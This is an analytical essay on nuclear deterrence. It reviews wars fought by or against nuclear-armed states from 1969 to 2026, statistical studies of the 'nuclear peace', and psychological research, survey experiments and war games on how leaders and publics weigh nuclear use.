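Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973 to recover the Sinai peninsula and the Golan Heights, which Israel had captured in 1967. Israel probably had a small nuclear arsenal by then, though it has never admitted to having one. Anwar Sadat, the Egyptian president, wanted to cross the Suez Canal, hold a strip of the far bank and force the great powers to take up a dispute on which diplomacy had stalled. He did not expect to defeat Israel. Israeli intelligence thought war unlikely because it believed Egypt would wait until it had the aircraft and missiles to strike deep into Israel.

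Syrian tanks nearly broke through on the Golan in the first days of the 1973 Arab-Israeli war. Arnan Azaryahu, an aide to an Israeli minister, later told the historian Avner Cohen that the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, had proposed preparing a nuclear demonstration and that the prime minister, Golda Meir, had refused. Israel recovered with conventional forces, crossed the Suez Canal and surrounded an Egyptian army. The Soviet Union then threatened to send troops, and the United States raised the alert level of its forces, including its nuclear ones. This confrontation between two countries that were not fighting in the war was one of its most dangerous moments. The superpowers pushed their allies into a ceasefire.

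Some writers think Israel's bomb kept the Arab war aims limited. It may have, but Egypt also had a conventional military reason to stay near the Suez Canal, since its troops depended on anti-aircraft missiles that could not protect them further east.

Argentina's military government seized the Falkland Islands, a British territory in the South Atlantic, in April 1982. Argentina had long claimed the islands, and the junta badly needed popular support at home. It expected Britain to protest and then negotiate, and the United States to stay neutral. Instead, Britain sent a fleet and, with American support, retook the islands by mid-June in a war that killed about 900 people. Britain had submarines armed with nuclear missiles, but the junta correctly assumed that it would not use them over islands with fewer than 2,000 inhabitants.

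Iran first attacked Israel from its own territory in April 2024, when it launched more than 300 drones and missiles in revenge for an air strike on its consulate in Damascus. Israel and its partners shot down nearly all of them, and Israel answered with one small strike. Later exchanges were bigger. In October 2024 Iran fired about 180 ballistic missiles, and Israel hit some 20 locations in Iran. In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities and military commanders. Over the next twelve days, Iranian missiles killed 28 people in Israel and Israeli strikes killed more than 1,000 in Iran. American bombers joined the attack on the nuclear sites, and the United States then pressed both sides to stop.

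The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and the opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Their stated goals included toppling the government and ending its nuclear programme. *Iran and the US say a Strait of Hormuz deal is close* (Becatoros, Magdy and Superville, 2026) reports that by August the two countries had achieved neither goal and the war had become a fight over the Strait of Hormuz, which used to carry a fifth of the world's traded oil and gas. Iran fired missiles at Israel throughout the early fighting and attacked shipping in the strait.

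Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) describes the June memorandum that was supposed to end the war. Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium, the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them, and the strait would reopen, but the agreement collapsed. *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (Salem, 2026) reports that Donald Trump told CNN in November that renewed attacks were "highly unlikely" if Tehran made progress. But two weeks later, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026), talks had stalled and the two sides were still exchanging strikes, though less intensely than in the spring. The American navy was blockading Iranian ports, and Iran claimed control of the strait.

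On 4 December an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz. *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz* (Pitas and Lang, 2026) reports that the American military's preliminary assessment blamed "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft. The military took two days to explain this publicly, and in that time a government could easily have blamed such a loss on the enemy.

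Israel's nuclear weapons have not stopped Iran from firing on Israeli cities. Iran's leaders presumably judged that Israel would not use them while its survival was not at risk and its defences were stopping most of the missiles, and so far they have been right. In terms of the earlier calculation, Iran, Argentina and Egypt all put the chance of nuclear retaliation close to zero, because the threat of it was not credible over stakes of that size.

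In the 2026 war, Iran's rulers were also fighting for their regime's survival, the situation that most worried Wohlstetter. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, so the war can't show what a cornered government with the bomb would do. The war does fit Waltz's claim that other states avoid driving a nuclear power to desperation, since the attackers chose a country without the bomb.

### Nuclear powers fighting each other

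In March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on Zhenbao, an uninhabited island in the Ussuri River that both countries claimed, and killed about 30 men. The island was worth almost nothing. The Soviet Union had invaded Czechoslovakia the year before, and Mao Zedong seems to have expected one sharp attack to make Soviet forces on the Chinese border more cautious.

It had the opposite effect. Soviet forces fought back with tanks and artillery, and in August they destroyed a Chinese unit on the border of Xinjiang, far to the west. A Soviet diplomat asked a US State Department official how the United States would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites. China had tested its first bomb only in 1964 and had little ability to retaliate. The two prime ministers met at Beijing airport in September and agreed to negotiate, but Chinese leaders still feared a surprise attack. In October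 they left the capital and put their forces on alert. The border talks opened a few days later.

Both governments drew back, which supports the reassurance argument. But one nuclear power had deliberately killed another's soldiers over a worthless island because it misjudged the response, and the other had then considered striking its rival's nuclear forces.

Thirty years later, India and Pakistan fought a war one year after both tested nuclear weapons. Pakistani soldiers posing as Kashmiri militants occupied mountain posts near Kargil, on the Indian side of the Line of Control that divides Kashmir. From there they could fire on the road that supplied Indian troops further north. The generals who planned the operation expected that India could not retake the heights. They also expected that foreign governments, afraid of a nuclear war, would stop the fighting and leave Pakistan with its gains.

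India attacked uphill with infantry, artillery and aircraft, but its government forbade its forces to cross the Line of Control. The fighting probably killed more than 1,000 soldiers. Foreign governments stepped in, but on India's side. Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, flew to Washington on 4 July 1999 and agreed to withdraw after President Clinton insisted on it.

Bruce Riedel, an adviser to Clinton who attended the meeting, later wrote that American intelligence had seen Pakistan preparing its nuclear missiles for possible use. When Clinton raised this, Sharif seemed surprised and denied having ordered it. Pakistani officers have disputed that Pakistan made any such preparations. If Riedel is right, Sharif, whose good sense ended the war, may not have known what his army was doing with its nuclear weapons.

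The latest war between the two countries lasted four days. On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and on 7 May India struck nine sites that it described as terrorist camps. Some of the sites were in Punjab, Pakistan's heartland. India called the strikes measured and seems to have hoped that Pakistan would not retaliate. Pakistan said it shot down several Indian aircraft. Each side attacked the other with drones and missiles.

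On 10 May Indian missiles hit Pakistani air bases, including Nur Khan, which is close to the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. India had good conventional reasons to attack an important air base, but Pakistani officers could have seen the strike as an attempt to cut off their nuclear command. The two sides accepted a ceasefire the same day. Pakistan credits American mediation, while India says the two armies agreed to it directly.

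India has gone further in each confrontation with Pakistan. In 1999 it stayed on its own side of the Line of Control. It sent raiders across the line in 2016, bombed a target inside undisputed Pakistani territory in 2019, and hit Pakistan's Punjab province and several air bases in 2025. None of these steps led to nuclear use, and each one made the next look safer.

### The stability-instability paradox

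The American political scientist Glenn Snyder described the logic behind such wars in 1965. According to the stability-instability paradox, the more confident two nuclear powers are that neither will start an all-out nuclear war, the freer they feel to fight smaller ones. Janice Gross Stein (2023) applies the paradox to the Cold War in *Escalation Management in Ukraine*, writing that mutual assured destruction made war between the superpowers less likely but conventional proxy wars safer to fight.

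With the same stakes as before, 100 to win and 10,000 to lose, a border attack is worthwhile if secure nuclear forces keep the chance of nuclear war at 0.1 per cent, but not if vulnerable forces raise it to 5 per cent. Securing the forces therefore makes the border attack worthwhile by making nuclear war less likely.

The political scientist S. Paul Kapur argues in *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace* (2005) that South Asia works differently, because Pakistan relies on the danger of nuclear war. India has the stronger army, so a Pakistani government that seizes some mountain territory needs a reason to think India will not invade in response. If India would gain 50 units of value by invading and lose 10,000 in a nuclear war, it will hold back only if it puts the risk of nuclear war above about 0.5 per cent. Pakistan therefore wants India to believe that the risk is real.

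Snyder and Kapur both expect border wars between nuclear powers. Snyder's account implies that making nuclear forces safer encourages these small wars, while Kapur's implies that it discourages them by removing the weaker side's protection. Kargil fits Kapur's account better, because the Pakistani plan counted on foreign alarm about nuclear war.

Either way, belief in the reassurance argument can raise the risk of nuclear war. Suppose leaders become more confident that wars will stay conventional, and wars become five times as common as a result. The total risk of nuclear war then goes up unless the risk in each war falls by at least four-fifths.

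### Ukraine and the red lines

Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 expecting to replace its government within days. It has relied on its nuclear weapons mainly to keep NATO out of the war. As the invasion began, Putin warned any country that stood in Russia's way of "consequences such as they have never seen in their history". He also announced a "special regime of combat duty" for his nuclear forces, which turned out to mean extra staff at command centres. According to Stein, Russia took no nuclear weapons out of storage for use and gave up no control over them in the first year, although it later moved some to Belarus. Putin's threats were therefore at best a weak version of the kind Schelling described, which work by making disaster more likely.

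President Joe Biden also set limits. He promised that American troops would not fight in Ukraine unless Russia attacked the United States or its allies, and that the United States would not try to remove Putin or encourage Ukraine to strike beyond its borders. He also warned that any use of nuclear weapons would have severe consequences. When Ukraine begged NATO to keep Russian aircraft out of its skies, Biden refused because American pilots might have had to shoot down Russian ones.

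Within those limits the United States and its allies sent weapons step by step, which Stein calls "learning by doing". They began with shoulder-fired missiles, waited to see what Russia did, and then sent rocket artillery, air defences, armoured vehicles and tanks. They also relaxed some of the original limits, and Ukraine tested others on its own. These were among the boldest steps:

| Date | What Ukraine or its allies did | How Russia responded |
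|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | Ukraine retook the city of Kherson, in a region Russia had annexed six weeks earlier | It withdrew its troops across the Dnipro river |
| May 2023 | Britain supplied missiles that could reach Crimea, despite Russian warnings that an attack there would "ignite judgment day" | It protested but did not attack NATO |
| August 2024 | Ukrainian troops occupied part of Russia's Kursk region | It fought them with conventional forces |
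| November 2024 | Ukraine fired longer-range American missiles into Russia | It loosened its nuclear doctrine and fired a new missile, without a nuclear warhead, at the city of Dnipro |
| June 2025 | Ukrainian drones destroyed bombers that can carry nuclear weapons | It continued its conventional air attacks |

Kursk is the most striking of these cases, because a country without nuclear weapons occupied part of the country with the largest nuclear arsenal. Ukraine took more than 1,000 square kilometres. It hoped to draw Russian troops away from the Donbas, gain land to trade in negotiations, and show its allies that they were too afraid of Russian threats. Putin called the attack a provocation and put his security service in charge of the response. Russian troops, with North Korean help, recovered nearly all the land by the following spring.

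Many people conclude from this record that Russia's red lines were a bluff. *Reading Russia's Nuclear Threats* (Stulberg, 2026) describes how observers came to see the threats as hollow after the nuclear strike feared in 2022 never happened. These observers criticized Western governments for delaying weapons that Ukraine needed. The delays were harmful. Stein judges that the threats failed to stop American aid but did limit how much arrived and how fast.

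The record shows only that Russia's threshold for using nuclear weapons lies beyond these steps, not where it lies. Russia's 2020 doctrine reserved nuclear weapons for responding to a nuclear attack or similar cases, or to a conventional attack that put "the very existence of the state" in jeopardy. Losing Kherson or a corner of Kursk did not come close to that. It may also matter that the steps were small. Russia might have reacted differently if NATO had sent everything at once in March 2022.

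Stein sees two dangers in learning by doing. The first is that leaders who take many small steps without any reaction may become overconfident, although they cannot know which step will go too far. The second is that Putin may not know his own threshold. Psychologists and economists have found that people sometimes discover what they prefer only by looking back at what they did. If that is true of Putin, no intelligence agency can use his plans to learn what he would do in defeat. The calculations behind the reassurance argument also become less useful, because they depend on a leader's preferences being settled before the crisis begins.

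The stability-instability paradox applies to both sides of the war in Ukraine. Russia could invade because its arsenal made NATO unwilling to fight for Ukraine, and NATO could arm Ukraine because its own arsenals deterred Russia from bombing the supply depots in Poland.

### Russia and NATO in late 2026

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and agreed on a declaration. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026), in *China and Russia release 'peace declaration' after Trump, Xi, Putin meeting*, report that the three leaders reaffirmed that nuclear war should never be fought. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had made the same pledge in 1985. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, points out that the declaration did not mention any ongoing war.

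The next day three Russian cruise missiles fell in south-eastern Poland, about 35 kilometres from European troops who were training for a possible peacekeeping mission in Ukraine. A Russian missile had also landed in Poland in July. The Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, said then that it had posed no direct threat, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Russian missile lands in Poland during Ukraine strikes*. This time he said the incident was probably an intentional provocation.

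NATO sent a surveillance plane. Its members could not agree whether to shoot down missiles over Ukraine before they reached Poland, according to ABC News' *Russian missile incident in Poland poses a new challenge to NATO* (2026). The Polish foreign minister thought shooting them down would count as self-defence if Ukraine asked for it. It would also bring NATO closer to the air war that Biden had refused to risk in 2022.

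Russia meanwhile sent contradictory messages about nuclear weapons. Dmitry Medvedev, the former president, wrote that Ukraine and NATO had "already created situations in which Russia considers the possibility of launching a nuclear strike" (Sanders, 2026, *Putin ally warns NATO has crossed Russia's nuclear strike red line*). Two days later, Trump's envoy Jared Kushner said Putin had assured American negotiators that he did not intend to use nuclear weapons. The next day, a Russian diplomat in Vienna accused NATO of rehearsing "a direct path to nuclear war" (Lemon, *Russian Diplomat Warns Nuclear War 'Inching Closer' With NATO*).

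Ukrainian drones hit a Russian cargo ship in the Gulf of Finland, and it drifted into Finnish waters. In early December a Russian drone strike damaged the German embassy in Kyiv, and Berlin summoned the Russian ambassador. Arab News' *Russia steps up pressure on Europe* (2026) also reports that Germany's military chief considered the missiles in Poland a clear signal to the West.

NATO's secretary-general, Mark Rutte, told Europeans to see such incidents as the work of "a desperate Russia not winning the war in Ukraine", and put Russian losses at more than 50,000 killed and wounded a month. He meant to encourage them, and he has an interest in saying this. But if he is right, Russia is approaching the conditions in which Stein expected escalation to be hardest to manage. Stulberg argued in July that Russian setbacks had already made the nuclear threats more credible and inadvertent escalation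 more likely. He worries especially about attacks on Russia's nuclear bombers, since small losses could add up until Russian leaders feared losing their ability to retaliate.

### Counting the wars

Individual wars cannot show how many others nuclear weapons prevented. Robert Rauchhaus tried to measure this in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (2009). He used yearly data on pairs of states from 1885 to 2000 to compare pairs in which both states, one state or neither had nuclear weapons. He allowed for other influences on war, such as distance, alliances, relative power and democracy.

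Rauchhaus found that war was far less likely when both states had nuclear weapons. When only one state had them, both war and lesser military disputes were more likely. Nuclear-armed pairs still got into lesser disputes, so he concluded that the evidence supported the stability-instability paradox.

Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller challenged these results in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015). They pointed out that the earlier estimates, taken literally, made pairs of nuclear-armed states about 2.7 million times less likely to go to war, which is implausibly large for a real effect. Estimates like this can appear when an outcome never occurs in one group, because the data then set no limit on the size of the estimated effect. Using methods better suited to such data, Bell and Miller found no significant difference between nuclear-armed pairs and other pairs in the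 rate of war or in smaller disputes.

They found more low-level conflict, but not more war, when only one state had the bomb. They attribute this to states widening their interests after acquiring nuclear weapons and so quarrelling with more countries. They found less support for the idea that weak states use the bomb as a shield while attacking stronger neighbours.

There are too few cases for the lack of a significant effect to show that nuclear weapons make no difference. By a rough count, pairs of nuclear-armed states had coexisted for a combined 700 years or so by 2000. Suppose that similar pairs without nuclear weapons go to war once every 500 years, and that nuclear weapons have no effect. We would then expect 1.4 wars in those 700 years, with a 25 per cent chance of none. Kargil usually counts as a war because of its death toll, so the actual number is one.

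Most of those years also belong to pairs such as Britain and the United States, which had no reason to fight. The useful evidence comes from a few rivalries, most importantly the Cold War. Two hostile superpowers avoided direct war for over forty years, which is impressive by the standards of earlier great powers. But Mueller and others attribute this to memories of the Second World War and satisfaction with the existing borders, and a single case cannot separate the effects of these causes from those of nuclear weapons.

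Later research has asked whether nuclear weapons help states get their way. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann's *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* (2017) examined more than 200 threats demanding a concession from another state, and found that nuclear-armed states were no more successful than others. By contrast, Matthew Kroenig's *The Logic of American Nuclear Strategy* (2018) found that in crises between nuclear powers, the side with more warheads won more often. The samples differ, since most of the threats in the first study did not involve two nuclear powers, and Kroenig's covered only about 20 crises.

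Melanie Sisson's *Nuclear credibility in theory and in practice* (Brookings, 2026) examines whether some American nuclear strategies have coincided with fewer nuclear crises than others. Any such comparison must account for the fact that presidents choose strategies in response to danger. A tough strategy adopted in a dangerous decade may coincide with many crises without having caused them.

### The dispute over deterrence failures

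In the 1980s Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein studied how leaders had decided to challenge deterrent threats. Their case studies included Egypt before the 1973 war and Argentina before the Falklands War, and several appeared in *Psychology and Deterrence* (1985), which they wrote with Robert Jervis. They found that challengers often acted out of weakness. Leaders who faced trouble at home or a worsening position abroad came to feel that they had to act, and then persuaded themselves that the other side would give way.

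If this is how wars start, deterrence can fail even when the defender has made a clear threat and has the forces to carry it out. A frightened leader may discount the threat because believing it would leave no way out. More weapons or firmer language might add to the fear and make deterrence more likely to fail.

Christopher Achen and Duncan Snidal replied in *Rational Deterrence Theory and Comparative Case Studies* (1989) that such cases are a biased sample. When deterrence works well, there is no crisis for a historian to study. Suppose 1,000 leaders would like to attack a rival and threats stop 950 of them. Of the 50 who attack, 40 have badly misjudged their opponent. A historian who studies only the attacks will find misjudgement in 80 per cent of them and may conclude that deterrence is unreliable, even though it worked 95 per cent of the time.

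Achen and Snidal also argued that the theory predicts what leaders will do and does not describe how they think. A leader can behave as though weighing costs and benefits without consciously calculating anything.

Lebow and Stein replied in the same issue of the journal *World Politics*. They argued that a theory that explains decisions by costs and benefits has to fit the way leaders actually make them, and that failures of deterrence are a fair place to check this. They also argued that successes are hard to count, because a leader who never meant to attack looks the same as one whom a threat has stopped. In a follow-up article in 1990, they reviewed 54 cases that Paul Huth and Bruce Russett had used to measure how often deterrence succeeds, and accepted fewer than a dozen as genuine tests.

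Both sides were right about different questions. Achen and Snidal showed that we cannot learn how often deterrence works by studying only its failures. But the objection from conflict is about how the 50 leaders who attacked judged risks. To learn that, we should study wars and crises, and a sample that included every peaceful rivalry would be misleading.

In the wars described here, leaders repeatedly misjudged their opponents. Mao expected the Soviet Union to become more cautious, the Argentine junta expected Britain to negotiate, Pakistan's generals expected to keep Kargil, and Putin expected Kyiv to fall. These were procedural failures, and in most of them leaders did not foresee how hard the other side would fight with conventional weapons. The leaders were right that their opponents would not respond with nuclear weapons, and those who had nuclear weapons did not use them when their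 plans failed.

They could also survive failure. China lost nothing important on the Ussuri, Pakistan gave up some mountain posts, and Russia still holds a large part of Ukraine. In October 1973, Israel probably came closer than any other nuclear-armed state to a defeat that would have threatened its existence, but the danger passed within days. Leaders of nuclear powers have often fought and have so far accepted stalemates and limited defeats without using the bomb, but none has yet had to choose between using it and losing the country.

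## How do people decide when nuclear use is an option?

The evidence about how people would decide whether to use nuclear weapons is indirect and comes from past crises, psychology experiments, opinion surveys and war games. Ordinary people often approve of nuclear use when surveyed, while officials in war games and leaders in real wars have mostly avoided it.

### Misreading the opponent

Before leaders can weigh a nuclear decision, they have to judge what the other side is doing. Robert Jervis drew on psychology and diplomatic history in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) to explain how they get this wrong. He argued that leaders tend to see other governments as more hostile, centralized and coordinated than they are, and to assume that their own intentions are obvious. For example, the political scientists Reid Pauly and Rose McDermott write in *The Psychology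 of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023) that many American officials during the Cold War thought the Soviet Union was completely united. These officials knew how divided their own government was, and assumed that Moscow knew it too.

On 27 October 1962, Kennedy and his advisers mistook the shooting down of Rudolf Anderson's U-2 over Cuba for a deliberate escalation by Moscow. The Americans knew that their other U-2, near Alaska, had only strayed off course, but Khrushchev complained to Kennedy the next day that the Soviets might easily have mistaken it for a nuclear bomber.

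A leader can reason correctly and still go badly wrong by misjudging how the opponent sees things. A leader might think there is a 20 per cent chance that a rival is planning to attack, and then see the rival put its forces on alert. If rivals planning an attack do this 90 per cent of the time, and rivals with no such plan do it 60 per cent of the time out of fear, the alert should raise the leader's estimate to about 27 per cent. But if the leader believes their country is too peaceful for anyone to fear, and so thinks a rival with no plan to attack would go on alert only 10 per cent of the time, the same alert would raise the estimate to about 69 per cent.

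A leader who is too quick to see enemies as hostile fails at procedural rationality, even if the leader's own aims are entirely moderate. Jervis's work is also a reason to be careful with the objection from conflict, because people who misjudge their enemies in this way may also be too quick to conclude from a war that the enemy's leader is unreasonable.

The opposite mistake is to assume that the enemy thinks as we do. *Thinking about Vladimir Putin's Thinking*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), uses Jonathan Renshon's term "mirroring risk" for projecting one's own view of a decision, and one's own tolerance for risk, onto an adversary. People who dismiss Putin's nuclear threats usually consider the harm he would suffer from using nuclear weapons, whereas the commentary considers the harm he would suffer if he were defeated without having used them.

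### Why a losing leader gambles

People tend to take more risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described this pattern in 1979 and called their explanation prospect theory. In one experiment, 80 per cent of people preferred a certain gain of 3,000 Israeli pounds to an 80 per cent chance of gaining 4,000. When Kahneman and Tversky turned the gains into losses, 92 per cent preferred an 80 per cent chance of losing 4,000 to a certain loss of 3,000, even though the gamble would lose them 3,200 on average.

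According to prospect theory, people judge outcomes against a reference point, which is usually what they have now or think they ought to have. Each further unit of loss hurts less than the one before. For simplicity, suppose the pain of a loss is its square root. A leader can accept a defeat with a loss of 900, or take a gamble with an even chance of losing nothing or 2,500. The gamble's average loss is 1,250, so it is the worse choice. But the defeat causes 30 units of pain, and the gamble causes only 25 on average, so the leader gambles.

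The effect could be large in a nuclear crisis. Suppose defeat is a loss of 1,000, and a limited nuclear strike would either prevent it or lead to an all-out war, a loss of 10,000. A leader who minimises the average loss will strike only if the chance of all-out war is below 10 per cent. A leader who weighs losses by their square roots will strike if it is below about 32 per cent. Pauly told Brailovska (2026), in *The Limits of Nuclear Deterrence*, that for most of the nuclear age the most likely path to nuclear use has been a conventional war going badly for a nuclear-armed government.

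Two enemies can both feel that they are losing. A government that has lost a province may compare any settlement with the old border, while the government that captured it already thinks of the province as its own. Any compromise then looks like a loss to both, and both may prefer to keep taking risks than accept it.

Prospect theory can also predict caution, because people give too much weight to small probabilities. In another of Kahneman and Tversky's experiments, 83 per cent of participants preferred a certain loss of 5 to a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 5,000. A leader who is not yet losing may therefore fear a remote chance of nuclear war more than its probability justifies. This fear strengthens deterrence in ordinary times, but it helps less once defeat is close and the leader is comparing two large losses.

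The theory also does not predict which reference point a leader will adopt, so historians can often find one that fits a decision after the fact. Leaders who are losing a war do sometimes withdraw, as the United States did in Vietnam and the Soviet Union did in Afghanistan, though neither country was fighting for its survival.

A leader can hate losses and still be rational. But describing the same outcomes differently can shift the reference point and reverse the leader's choice. A leader might choose one plan when an adviser says how many soldiers each plan would save, and another when the adviser says how many would die. A procedurally rational leader would choose the same plan both times.

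### Anger, revenge and self-control

Pauly and McDermott think Schelling's account of brinkmanship, in which events may slip out of control, leaves out the person who makes the decision. After almost any accident, somebody still has to choose what to do next. Even an accidental nuclear explosion becomes a nuclear war only if the other side responds with nuclear weapons. If leaders always chose rationally, they would stop, and the risk wouldn't frighten anyone.

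Pauly and McDermott trace the danger of brinkmanship to accidents, leaders' imperfect control of themselves and their imperfect control of others. They argue that people cannot reliably predict what they will do when they are angry, humiliated or afraid, so even a leader with full authority over the weapons may act unpredictably. In their account, accidents are dangerous largely because of how people react to them.

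Angry people take more risks and are more confident of winning, while frightened people are more pessimistic and cautious. The same incident could therefore make an angry leader attack and a frightened one retreat. Pauly and McDermott expect emotional escalation to be sudden, with little change until some event provokes a very large response. Leaders may not see this coming, because people at the top of hierarchies tend to overestimate how much they control.

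Diplomats have cited anger in their threats. During the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, told Henry Kissinger that officials in Moscow "have become so angry, they want troops". In 1991 the American secretary of state, James Baker, warned Iraq's foreign minister that if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons, the American people "would demand vengeance".

The desire for revenge eases the credibility paradox, because people often want to hurt those who have hurt them, whether or not they gain by it. Pauly and McDermott conclude that this desire supports nuclear deterrence far more than rational theories account for. They also think it makes a limited nuclear war hard to stop, since leaders who have just suffered a nuclear strike are unlikely to think calmly about their next move.

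The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly laboratory research and stories from conventional wars, such as soldiers massacring the inhabitants of a city after a long siege. Dobrynin and Baker also had good reason to exaggerate how angry their countries were or would be. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann object that leaders in real crises try to stay in control, and call the opposite view "the brinkmanship myth". Pauly and McDermott reply that scholars have looked for chance in events when they should have looked for it in people. That may be right, but it is hard to test because observers usually notice a leader's self-control only when it fails.

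A leader who wants revenge whatever the consequences can still be instrumentally rational, but one who loses self-control and orders a strike in a rage, against everything they wanted an hour before, is not. If national leaders lose control this way, it weakens the reassurance argument more than biased estimates do, because the argument depends, at the very least, on leaders acting on their wish to survive.

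### What the public would approve

In survey experiments, researchers ask people to decide for themselves whether to use nuclear weapons. They typically give randomly chosen groups slightly different versions of a fictional news story and compare the answers.

Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013), in *Atomic Aversion*, tested how Americans weigh the military usefulness of nuclear weapons. According to Pacific Standard's *How We Learned to Set Aside Our Moral Qualms*, the polling firm YouGov recruited five groups of about 150 people, who read that terrorists with stolen nuclear weapons had a base in Syria. In the scenario, the United States could attack the base with conventional or nuclear weapons, and the nuclear attack always had a 90 per cent chance of success.

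| Chance that a conventional attack succeeds | Preferred the nuclear attack | Would approve of a nuclear attack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | about 20% | nearly 48% |
| 70% | 51.4% | 55.7% |
| 45% | 68.6% | 77.2% |

In another version, the nuclear attack was twice as likely to succeed as the conventional one but would kill 25,000 Syrian civilians rather than 100. Even then, 39 per cent preferred the nuclear attack. Press had expected much stronger resistance, and said that "you barely have to put a finger on the scale".

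These results are evidence against a strong public taboo on using nuclear weapons. Washington Monthly's *Americans Don't Think That Using Nuclear Weapons Is a Taboo* (2011) explains that people with a true taboo do not easily abandon it when the costs and benefits change. But people who switch to the weapon more likely to destroy a terrorist's nuclear bomb are choosing a means that suits their aim, so the results do not show that the respondents were irrational.

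*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017) reports an experiment that adapted the American decision to drop the atomic bomb in 1945 for a fictional war that Iran had started. In the scenario, as *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War* (Preble, 2017) describes it, the war had already killed more than 10,000 American soldiers. The president could invade, which would kill perhaps 20,000 more, or bomb an Iranian city to end the war. Depending on the version, the bombing was a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, a nuclear strike that would kill 2 million, or a conventional strike that would kill 100,000.

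Most respondents preferred a strike that would kill 100,000 Iranians to an invasion, whichever weapon the president used. Washington Monthly's *Nuclear Testing* reports that almost half still preferred a strike when it would kill 2 million. According to The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*, just over 59 per cent said they would support a president who ordered a nuclear strike, whether it would kill 100,000 people or 2 million.

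In another version, Sagan and Valentino offered respondents a peace deal. Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Khamenei, would keep a spiritual role without political power and would not face trial for war crimes, and the war would end without an invasion or a nuclear strike. Only 41.1 per cent chose the deal, while 40.3 per cent still preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians. The aims of those who rejected the deal look immoderate, because they turned down a tolerable compromise to punish an enemy. This is clearer evidence against reasonableness than anything in the Syrian scenario.

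In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, Slovic and colleagues (2026) presented the Iranian scenario to 2,957 American adults in 2024. They varied the number of American soldiers who would die if the ground war continued, and told respondents that the United States would win either way. With no mention of American deaths, 13.8 per cent preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians. At 40,000 American deaths, 50 per cent did. For a strike that would kill 2 million, support rose from 14.8 to 35.9 per cent.

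More than a fifth of respondents preferred a nuclear strike when it would save only 100 soldiers. In that scenario, it hardly mattered to them whether the strike would kill 100,000 Iranians or 2 million. People struggle to feel 20 times as much horror at 20 times as many deaths, which Slovic and colleagues call psychic numbing.

As prospect theory predicts, a nuclear strike that reduced American deaths from 8,000 to zero got more support than one that reduced them from 20,000 to 12,000, though both would save 8,000 soldiers. The difference in support depended on whether any American losses remained.

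Next, the researchers gave everyone all three options at once: the ground war, the strike that would kill 100,000 people and the one that would kill 2 million. Among respondents who had first seen only the deadlier strike, support for using a nuclear weapon rose from 27.6 to 40 per cent. One respondent called the smaller strike "kind of like a bargain".

Someone can consistently accept killing 100,000 people to save the troops but reject killing 2 million, so this rise is not necessarily a mistake. Comparing the two groups gives better evidence of one. Only 32.2 per cent of those who had first seen the smaller strike chose a nuclear weapon at this stage. Both groups now had the same options, and which strike each had seen first was random, so considering the worse strike first seems to have raised support for nuclear use by about 8 percentage points. This counts against procedural rationality,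 and it matters because military planners also give presidents a menu of options.

Support for a nuclear strike also varied with personality. Slovic and colleagues measured punitive attitudes with eight questions on topics such as the death penalty, abortion and whether some people deserve to suffer. The most punitive third or so were almost five times as likely to support a strike as the least punitive. Republicans were about twice as likely as Democrats to support one, but the gap nearly vanished among highly punitive respondents. If leaders vary as much as these respondents, a country's nuclear decisions could depend heavily on who is in office.

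Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino asked similar questions in Britain, France, Israel and the United States in 2022, and found substantial support for nuclear use in all four countries. By contrast, when Michal Smetana and Michal Onderco asked Russians about a hypothetical war with NATO, most opposed using nuclear weapons. The scenarios differed, and NATO can retaliate, so the comparison does not show that Russians are more peaceful.

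### The evidence for restraint

In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald argued that leaders have avoided using nuclear weapons partly because they came to see it as wrong. Deterrence cannot fully explain why the United States did not use them against opponents that had none. In 1953, President Eisenhower's secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, complained about the taboo on atomic weapons and wanted to remove it, which suggests that it was constraining him.

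The historical record allows other explanations too. Slovic and colleagues attribute American restraint in Korea and Vietnam to the memory of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and also to fear of escalation with the Soviet Union and China, concern for America's reputation, and worry about seeming racist by bombing another Asian country. A leader with no moral objection to nuclear weapons could have held back for most of these reasons. Moral objections are hard to separate from the other reasons, because a strong taboo would itself make nuclear use damaging to a country's reputation.

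War games offer evidence about officials without requiring a real crisis. Players take the roles of governments, receive reports about a fictional crisis and decide what to do. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), Pauly examined declassified records of 26 Cold War games played by American officials and military officers. He found the players reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even against opponents that had none. Their reluctance contrasts sharply with the public's readiness to bomb a fictional Iran.

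However, in Proud Prophet, a large war game that the Pentagon ran in 1983, the American side tried limited nuclear strikes, and the strategist Paul Bracken recounts that the fighting grew into an all-out nuclear war. The players were following strategies that existed at the time. Even officials who are reluctant to use the first nuclear weapon may therefore be unable to control what happens after they use it.

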